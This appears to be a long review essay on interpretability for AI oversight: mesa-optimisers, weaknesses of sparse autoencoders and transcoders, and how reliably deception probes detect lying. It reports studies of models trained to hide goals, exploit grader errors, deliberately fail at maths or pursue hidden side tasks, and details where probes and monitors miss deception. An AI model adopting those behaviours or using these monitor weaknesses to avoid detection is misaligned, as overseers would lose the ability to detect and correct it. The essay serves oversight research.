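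Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raises a different objection. It accepts that tools are possible but argues that people will not stick to them, because agents are faster and more intelligent. If human approval takes up half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed, so competitors will remove the human. A system that can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will also learn more than one that cannot. It can refrain from acting when acting does not help, so in principle it should never do worse.

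Gwern concedes that a linear model may be extremely safe, but thinks it hopeless to expect everyone to use one. The pressure leads people to replace a linear probe with something else, but does not turn the probe itself into an agent. Interpretability research partly supports this. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that HARP finds the main concepts in an activation better than either an SAE or an activation oracle does, and it can do so because it chooses its own next query. But an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to run on everything a model does, whereas probes and SAEs use so little compute that they might cover it. This gives simple instruments a competitive advantage where an overseer has to check all the traffic.

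Karnofsky also predicted, as *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* points out, that we should expect general AI to work as a tool by default. The agents that overseers now have to monitor are evidence against that prediction. He had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the risks. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reports that he changed his view of those risks as he got to know the field.

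### Can training put a planner inside an instrument?

Whether a system is a tool in Karnofsky's sense depends on what happens to its answer, so a tool can still do a great deal of searching internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by this internal search. An optimiser is a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The route planner in Google Maps is an optimiser by this definition, though it is harmless and its programmers wrote its objective.

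Training is a search through parameter values, so every trained instrument is the product of an optimiser. The worry is that it might also contain one, which Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimiser*. Nobody writes a mesa-optimiser's objective. It is whatever happened to work during training, and it may later differ from the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the doors in a maze where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might head for red objects instead. Its behaviour in the first maze would not have shown whether it had learned to seek doors or red objects.

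They use a toy model to explain when training would favour an inner search. Training has a budget *P*, and the system has to cope with *N* different situations, each needing its own response. Training can spend the budget on tuning responses in advance, which spreads it over all *N* situations. Or it can spend part of the budget, *f*(*x*), on building a search of power *x*, which the system can then apply in full to whichever situation it meets. The total for each situation is

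(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each unit of search power uses 40 of it, which allows at most 25 units. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each situation 1,000/10 = 100, and search alone gives each 25. With 100 situations, tuning gives each only 10 while search still gives 25, so more varied tasks favour an inner search.

The model requires an architecture that can implement a search. Hubinger and colleagues note that a lookup table, which learns the output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimiser. Much the same is true of a linear probe, because no values of *w* and *b* implement a search, however varied its task or long its training. An SAE or transcoder comes slightly closer to searching, since its encoder scores thousands of features and keeps those that score above zero. But the encoder scores each feature once, on its own, and does not try combinations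 or predict their consequences.

A language-model describer meets most of the conditions that favour an inner search. It has a large capacity, takes activations from almost any text as input, and can use its own writing as memory for longer computations. Language models also learn from human writing, and Hubinger and colleagues suspect that modelling people, who often plan, gives a system machinery it could use for planning. These are hypotheses. In 2019 the researchers were certain that existing systems did not contain dangerous mesa-optimisers, but admitted that this would be hard to tell without a precise general definition of an optimiser. Still, the hypotheses are enough to show that an NLA's architecture, unlike a probe's, does not exclude a planner.

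An NLA could also be able to plan without learning to do so in its own training, because its verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model and so starts with any planning ability the target has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence of planning in one such target, Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's explanation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". They changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted the difference into a change to the model's activations and let the model continue. About half the time the second line ended with the new rhyme, which suggests that the model had chosen its ending before it started the line.

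If the target has a hidden aim, the copy may start with it too. The same researchers tested a version of this by making an NLA from a model that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that graded it, and to conceal this. The explanations exposed the behaviour, and sometimes named the fictional study from which the model had learned about the errors. One possible reason is that training rewards the verbaliser for putting as much as it can about the activation into words, regardless of what the target itself would disclose. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model with a planted aim, and nothing in the NLA's design ensured it.

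### Agency and accuracy

Every guarantee about a probe's agency holds even if its weights are drawn at random. Such a probe has no memory, takes no actions and cannot plan, but its scores are worthless, and nobody could tell it from a good probe by inspecting the equation. HARP, by contrast, chooses actions from start to finish, yet its conclusions may well be right. It also returns a log of its steps and a linear probe for each concept it finds. Balasubramanian and Feizi say these outputs allow people to use a powerful language model without having to trust it.

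This resembles the division of labour between a program that searches for proofs and the kernel that checks them, but less can be checked here. Anyone can use HARP's direction for "music" to recompute every score it gives. To find out whether the direction tracks music, they need labelled examples, as they would with any other probe. An instrument's design therefore settles whether it is non-agentic only when the instrument is simple, and never settles whether it is accurate.

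## Does a well-scoring sparse autoencoder show what the model computes?

Researchers have no list of a language model's real concepts to check a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) features against, so they judge the SAE by its scores. But an SAE can sometimes score better by getting the concepts wrong.

### When the wrong dictionary scores better

Suppose a model represents two concepts, deception and French, in an activation with two entries. A deceptive English text gives (1, 0), an honest French text gives (0, 1), and a deceptive French text gives (1, 1). The three kinds of text are equally common. A sparse autoencoder's sparsity penalty uses the sum of its feature strengths, called the L1 penalty. Builders usually fix every feature's direction at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the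 strengths.

One possible dictionary contains only the two true concepts. Another adds a third feature for their combination. This feature has direction (0.71, 0.71), so activating it at a strength of 1.41 gives (1, 1).

| Activation | L1 cost with the two true concepts | L1 cost with the combination added |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 1.14 |

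Both dictionaries rebuild all three activations perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower sparsity penalty. An ordinary SAE encoder can implement that dictionary. The first feature computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), the second ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) and the third ReLU(1.41(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)), so exactly one feature is active for each text.

The first feature is now active on deceptive English texts and inactive on deceptive French ones. Someone who looked at the texts that activate it would see that they are all deceptive and label the feature "deception". An overseer who relied on that label would miss every deceptive French text.

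There are proofs that SAEs find the true features, but only under narrow conditions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) summarises one 2026 result that requires the features to be extremely sparse and no two feature directions to have a positive dot product.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested recovery on artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four current kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all the features were equally common, a kind called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, recovered 99.9% of them. The data therefore contained enough information to find the features.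 The other three kinds recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. (On this scale, 0% is no better than always guessing the average activation and 100% is perfect.)

In a more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. All four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is discouraging for overseers, who often care about things that rarely happen in ordinary text. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently of each other, but Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder.

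### Random models and random dictionaries

When researchers study a real language model, they can run a control experiment by applying the same method to something that cannot have the property they are looking for. If the control scores just as well, the score is not evidence of the property.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on models that had learned nothing. The ordinary models were from Pythia, an open family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. To make the others, they replaced Pythia's trained parameters with random numbers of similar size. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge which words would activate the feature. The more often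 it was right, the higher the feature's interpretability score.

For the largest model, the scores from the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word never produced the same input twice. This control scored close to chance. The test can therefore detect an absence of structure, but a high score doesn't require the structure to come from anything the model has learned.

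Most features of the randomised models were simple, and many responded to only one or a few words. Even a random network passes on information about the input word, and each word is rare, so an SAE can find features for individual words. The labels for these features may be quite accurate, but they describe the text more than any learned computation.

Heap and colleagues could also distinguish trained from randomised models by measuring how widely a feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers held more abstract concepts, while in randomised models the features stayed simple. The interpretability scores of trained and randomised models also differed more when the models were small. They therefore conclude only that a high average score does not guarantee that an SAE has found learned computation.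 SAEs trained on real models may still have found it.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they did the same to the encoder. In a third, training could adjust the directions but had to keep each one close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two at right angles.) These are their results for one kind of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google:

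| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the single feature that best predicts a property such as a text's language or topic. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test tries to change one fact without changing others, for example by getting the model to place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

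Random directions do strikingly well at probing. Among more than 70,000 features, some will correlate with almost any property by chance. But the claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is a little too strong, because it relies on comparing the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each test. In Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests, the trained SAEs outperformed the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

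The interpretability result is also weaker than it looks. The SAE with near-random directions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one, but its encoder was trained, and the score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The score is therefore fairly good evidence that an encoder has learned something, but poor evidence about the directions that the decoder adds up, which researchers use when they edit a model.

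### Testing the benchmarks

Researchers compare new kinds of SAE using SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether these tests give the same result when repeated, and whether their scores rise as an SAE trains and match the ground truth on artificial data.

Two tests did badly. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that doctors are men. It switches off the SAE features most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In some settings the score fell as the SAE trained, so an untrained SAE would have scored higher than a trained one. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for the artificial data by hand from the true features, and it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on this test. The other, Targeted Probe Perturbation, checks whether switching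 off the features for one category leaves related categories alone. In its usual setting, its scores barely correlated with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

Probing scores tracked the true quality of the directions better, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. A version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable test in the audit. But probing scores reach their ceiling early, so an SAE with mediocre directions can still score almost perfectly. When the probe could use 16 features, it detected a single true feature with more than 99% accuracy on nearly every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

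Similar SAEs are also hard to tell apart. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and the variants differed by more than chance on only 7 of 34 measures. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other 27, a different variant scored best in each repetition. Chanin could not check interpretability scores against the truth, because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

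### Different runs, different features

An SAE's parameters start as random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If an SAE uncovered the model's own concepts, changing the seed should make little difference. But Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that only about 30% of features were shared between runs that differed only in their seed. The size of the dictionary matters too, because a bigger one can contain different features, not just more of them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2025 work by Leask and colleagues, who argue that SAE features are not canonical units, meaning that there is no single set of basic pieces for all SAEs to find.

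Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, to see which features reappeared. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

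Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their explanations mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the space of activations, as two surveyors can map the same field using different grid lines. This suggests that the features were not simply noise. An overseer can therefore have more confidence in a group of such features than in any one of them, although SAE labels normally describe features one at a time.

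Users can therefore train several SAEs and give less weight to features that appear in only one. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the most stable features of many runs, and these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. But stable features can still be wrong. In the example of deceptive French texts, the same incentive favours the combined feature in every run, so the same mistake could appear in all of them.

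Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, treat stability across training runs as a minimum requirement. They call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give nearly the same dictionary and feature strengths, apart from the order and sign of the features. If two runs give different results, at least one of the results is wrong.

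They prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary is not always enough, because the same features may describe an activation in more than one way. The three-feature dictionary above can rebuild (1, 1) either from the first two features, each at strength 1, or from the third at strength about 1.41. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but only the first includes the "deception" feature.

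The problem arises because the third direction lies at only 45 degrees to each of the others. Nelson and colleagues prove that descriptions are nearly unique if the features that real activations use are close enough to perpendicular, which users can measure on a trained SAE. They also changed the standard design, partly by allowing features to have negative strengths, and obtained greater stability and lower reconstruction error. This is progress toward making two runs agree, but Nelson and colleagues say that without access to the true concepts, nobody can measure whether the features the runs agree on are the concepts that the model uses.

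### SAEs against simpler methods

Some researchers put these questions aside and ask whether SAEs help with a practical job. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect properties of text. Some used SAE features and others used simpler methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations. The researchers chose conditions in which a dictionary of meaningful concepts ought to help:

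- few training examples
- very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples
- wrong labels
- test texts that differed from the training texts

SAE probes outperformed simpler probes on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler probes did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed good at exposing false correlations and mislabelled data, but Kantamneni and colleagues found ways to get similar results without them.

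According to Chanin, two other reports from 2025 reached similar conclusions. AxBench compared methods of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. SAEs did worse than giving the model a written instruction or using the average difference between two groups of activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that SAEs underperformed on a probing task relevant to safety, and said in its report's title that it was giving SAE research lower priority.

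Some interpretability researchers think the probing results reveal more about the task than about SAEs. A probe restricted to a few SAE features will generalise better only if the property depends on a few concepts, and it might not, even if the SAE had decomposed the activations perfectly. They think a fairer test would use the human-readable labels that SAEs offer and probes lack. For example, someone building a profession classifier could switch off the gender features without any examples labelled by gender.

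This is a good point about what the experiments can establish, but it is less reassuring for an overseer. Overseers want to detect harmful intent, among other things, and if a simple probe does this much better than an SAE, the SAE has probably missed or distorted the relevant concept. The proposed alternative, switching off unwanted features, also needs a reliable test. Spurious Correlation Removal is based on this idea, but it is one of the two benchmarks that Chanin advises people to avoid.

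### What replacing a component with a transcoder tests

Since a transcoder imitates a component's calculation, researchers can replace an MLP in the language model with the transcoder and check whether the model still makes the same predictions. This test has no exact equivalent for an SAE.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three versions of this test. Researchers can replace a single MLP with a transcoder. They can replace all the MLPs but give each transcoder the input its MLP would have received in the original model. Or they can replace all the MLPs and let earlier transcoders' errors affect the later ones. Transcoders that reproduced their MLPs' computations exactly would do about equally well on all three, so a large gap between the results is a warning sign.

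Results vary widely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes models in which cross-layer transcoders replace all the MLPs. If researchers do not add back the reconstruction errors, such a model's most likely next word matches the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

Agreement can be much higher. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a small model, built with transcoders, agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. The paper had found no circuit of a certain kind in the small model, and it argues that agreement this high rules out poor transcoders as the reason. But a circuit is a set of connected steps inside the model, and matching outputs do not guarantee that the replacement reproduces those steps.

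Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread demonstrates the problem by training a transcoder on a toy model that calculates absolute values, using data with a repeated example. Suppose an MLP removes the minus signs from a list of three numbers, and the input (1, −1, 1), whose correct output is (1, 1, 1), is especially common. A transcoder that handles each number separately needs three features at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 3. Another transcoder could use one feature that recognises the whole input and returns the stored answer, for a penalty of only 1.73. Both give the same output, but the second has memorised it.

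The difference appears when the input changes slightly. If the first input number rises from 1 to 1.1, the MLP's output becomes (1.1, 1, 1), but a single memorised feature can only raise or lower all three outputs together.

A transcoder's method can differ only so much from the model's, because it has to match the model after each MLP and has only one simple step in which to do it. The Transformer Circuits Thread compares this to two sorting programs, which would probably be the same program if their memory had to be identical after every step.

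Cross-layer transcoders loosen this restriction by letting a feature contribute directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a small logical model that these transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Suppose A produces B in one layer of the original model and B produces C in the next. A cross-layer transcoder can use one fewer feature by letting A write both B and C. An overseer reading the transcoder's circuit would conclude that blocking B leaves C unaffected, although blocking B would prevent C in the original model.

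Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured something similar in real language models. They compared how the transcoder's output and the MLP's output respond to small changes in a given input. On a scale where 1 means that the two responses point in the same direction, one transcoder for a mid-sized Gemma model scored about 0.3. Nearly all of that came from features that closely copied individual MLP neurons. The remaining features scored about 0.05 on their own.

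Those other features also tended to change with the seed, and with one training method many stayed close to their random starting values. Making the dictionary larger helped little. About 9,800 of 32,000 features had a close match in a second run, compared with about 22,000 of a million.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared transcoders with the MLP's own most active neurons plus one small trained correction. The neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately but preserved the model's predictions better. So some of the transcoders' advantage in reconstruction must come from details that the model hardly uses. This is the clearest evidence that a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a better account of the model's behaviour.

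The other features may still be useful. Transcoders isolated specific two-word phrases much better than neurons did. A transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in about 76% of cases, while a neuron did so in almost none. In one example, transcoders also separated the colour red from the unrelated meanings of several neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model really represents such concepts separately. They studied models of up to 27 billion parameters and only small changes to the input, so a transcoder might do better or worse under large changes.

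### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some gave positive results by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem with a deeper cause. It distinguishes four kinds of failure, and the research on SAEs has examples of each:

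- *Estimation error* is variation due to the seed or the choice of data.
- *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when no sparse dictionary can rebuild the activations well.
- *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the two descriptions of (1, 1).
- A *mismatch* occurs when researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, for instance when they score how well a label predicts activity and conclude that the model computes with that concept.

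Better statistics can deal with much of this. Researchers can compare a result with a null hypothesis, which describes what they would see if the effect were absent. For a neural network, this might mean randomising all the parameters, randomising one block of layers or shuffling the labels. Each version rules out a different mundane explanation. The comparison may need only 20 randomised models, because the probability that the real model would outscore all of them by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

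Non-identifiability is harder to fix, because more data of the same kind can't distinguish between explanations that fit all of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, and narrowing the set by testing the model in richer ways, usually by intervening on it. For an SAE, reporting the whole set could mean naming the region of activation space that all the runs share, instead of presenting one run's features as the answer.

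Researchers usually support an important claim with further experiments on the features involved, and Bricken and colleagues had found no single number that satisfied them. It is fair to reply, then, that careful studies of a few features do not treat average scores as proof. But a dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, and for most of them a score and an automatic label are the only evidence anyone has.

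Another reply is that SAEs are good for generating hypotheses, but this defends them only when a feature is active. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the reply and excludes exploratory work from its demands. If an active feature makes an auditor suspect something, the auditor can look for evidence elsewhere, and a bad lead wastes only time. Overseers would also like to infer from an inactive "deception" feature that a text is honest, but an inactive feature gives the auditor no lead to check. In the two-concept example, that inference would be wrong for half of the deceptive texts, even though the reconstruction error is zero on every one.

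## What does a probe's accuracy show?

A probe's builders have labelled examples, so they can hold some back and measure how often the probe agrees with the labels. This makes a probe seem easier to grade than a sparse autoencoder. However, overseers want to know about cases that nobody has labelled, such as whether a new model is lying about its goals. How much they can learn about those cases from the probe's accuracy depends on several choices that they can't check from the accuracy alone.

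### Labels, layers and thresholds

Someone has to decide which examples have the property. This is fairly simple for misuse. Google runs probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that security experts chose and labelled the short requests. An expert can usually tell from the text whether it asks for help with an attack.

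Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, which is probably reacting to a trigger rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions in a fiction, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, which would make its false statements sincere. Existing labels may also be wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had a language model recheck the answer key behind one lie-detection dataset. The model disagreed with 13% of the labels on answers marked honest and 34% on answers marked as lies.

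Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided the question of intent in the data for their probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's last reply contains a statement the model should know to be false. In many, the model answers a question and then says whether its answer was accurate, so a reader can tell from the transcript whether the second reply is true. An AI judge disagreed with only about 0.74% of the labels. The labels are good because these lies are easy to identify, so it remains unclear whether a probe trained on them will catch other lies.

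Next, the builders choose which layers of the model to read. No theory predicts which layer will represent deception most clearly, so they try several or follow a rule of thumb. Kramár and colleagues use one layer from the middle of the model, while Hollinsworth and colleagues use six, spread between 30% and 90% of its depth. Kramár and colleagues also trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the fewest errors on a separate set of validation examples. This is sensible, but it favors the probe that best suits those particular examples, and another of the 100 often did much better on the final test.

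Finally, a probe needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm. A common method is to run the probe on harmless text and set the threshold so that 1% of the texts exceed it. Small details in this step can change the results a lot. A well-known 2025 deception probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the probe's released code had set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the texts, instead of each text's average score as the method specified. When they corrected this, detection on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

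Google's threshold also depends on a judgement about how serious each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose it to minimise a weighted error rate, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. A company more worried about attacks could give missed attacks more weight and set a different threshold for the same probe.

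Many researchers postpone choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks examples, but not whether anyone knows where to put the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) therefore requires separate evidence for the claim that an alarm is calibrated. It cites work in which interventions triggered by a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 could make an agent less successful.

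### Present, used or detectable

If a deception probe is right on 98% of held-out examples, people might conclude that the activations contain information about deception, that the model uses this information when it deceives, or that the probe will catch deception in new situations. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

Even the claim that the information is present needs a control, because a flexible probe can learn a task without relying much on the model's representations. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* for probes used to study grammar. They gave each word a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be class 7, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model doesn't represent the labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, the 97% would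 be weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

A control task reveals when a probe has learned too much of the task itself instead of relying on what the model represents, but a simple probe can still detect the wrong property. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B, an open model, to distinguish deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation. Each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark, with 250 questions apiece. The probe was 100% accurate at layer 32 of 40. The researchers then removed from the activations whatever a linear formula could predict from the question's benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

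Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that the probe detected only the format goes further than the experiment allows, because the probe's accuracy on this dataset cannot distinguish detecting the format from detecting the kind of reasoning. Each benchmark supplied exactly one kind of reasoning, so removing all linear information about the benchmark also removes all linear information about the kind of reasoning. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three kinds separately. A further experiment weakly supports their conclusion, because pushing activations from one kind of reasoning towards another had no significantly greater effect than pushing them in random directions (*p* = 0.286).

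Deception probes can have the same problem. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe built on one family of models also worked on two others, but that this transfer was more fragile once the researchers controlled for prompt length.

Information can also be present without affecting what the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to judge statements deceptively, answering only "True" or "False", and used an SAE to split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

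The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Removing the features that ranked highly only for the probe shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared features did. So the features that best match a probe's direction may reflect the probe more than the model.

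The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of the answers, so that direction does affect the model, but the attempt to identify the responsible features from the probe's weights failed. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest, since 86 of 90 changes in one test were from "True" to "False", regardless of the facts. The main experiment covers one layer of one model and depends on the SAE. When Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a probe for cheating in code, the SAE preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, and they could not draw conclusions about the features.

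A probe can detect deception by reading information that plays no part in causing it. But there is more reason to expect a probe to keep working if it reads information the model uses to deceive. If the model cannot deceive without that information, the probe should work for as long as the model deceives in that way. A probe that reads a by-product of deception could stop working, because further training could remove the by-product and leave the deception.

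### Deception probes in new situations

Probes' accuracy at detecting deception varies widely. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear probes on held-out cases of deception. It also cites an average of 0.376 in unfamiliar domains across four models that had undergone reinforcement learning, none of which had been trained to evade the probe. In a third study it cites, the AUROC was 0.374 for prompted deception. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score honest text as more deceptive than lies.

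Cooney and colleagues, at UK AISI, compared models told to lie with 13 models they had trained to lie. Each of the 13 has a hidden behaviour that it discusses in its private reasoning but denies when asked. One, for example, treats the user as a woman and uses feminine grammar when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers measured each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers it classifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5.

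| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The AUROC of the 2025 probe fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but its threshold, set on ordinary responses, no longer separated them. A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82. That comparison favors the language model, because the test included only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

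Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues published the best results so far, using their much larger dataset and probes that read many layers and positions. One test, SHADE-Arena, gives an agent an ordinary task and sometimes tells it to carry out a hidden one too. Their strongest probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language-model monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On a second test, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on one model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

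Some of their choices would be difficult to copy in deployment. They set the thresholds using the harmless steps in the test itself, which a developer could not do for future traffic. They also inserted a question and a ready-made answer before each reading. On BashArena the question was about "a hidden side task", because less specific questions led to false alarms in long episodes, but an overseer will not always know what to ask about.

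They also tested eight models trained to hide a goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the models, 81% and 83% for the two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 63% for the one that deliberately fails at maths. This is a large improvement on the earlier results. But a much simpler method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and measure how much probability it gives to admitting the lie. This did about as well, with a median AUROC of 91.3% compared with 90.8% for the probe.

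One model promotes a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. When it denied this to a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. When it gave the same denial to a user of the free service, the probe caught 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, and that this persona may not "believe" it has the goal. They offer a similar explanation for the maths model, whose AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of it failing on purpose. They may well be right, and they investigated further with other tools. But if researchers can explain a miss by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying, the test no longer measures the probe alone. And if the explanation is right, an auditor who happens to question the wrong persona could find no sign of deception in a model that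 still has the hidden behaviour.

The model may also change after the probe is finished. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that most probes still work after quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, but that fine-tuning often makes them unreliable. In many cases the information is still in the activations, but the probe's direction no longer lines up with it. Developers will not notice unless they measure the probe's accuracy again.

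### Probes in production

The Gemini probes show how much inputs can change between training and use. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short inputs, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request hidden among large amounts of code.

| Detector | False alarms on ordinary short requests | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in long inputs | Missed attacks disguised by an AI model |
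|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

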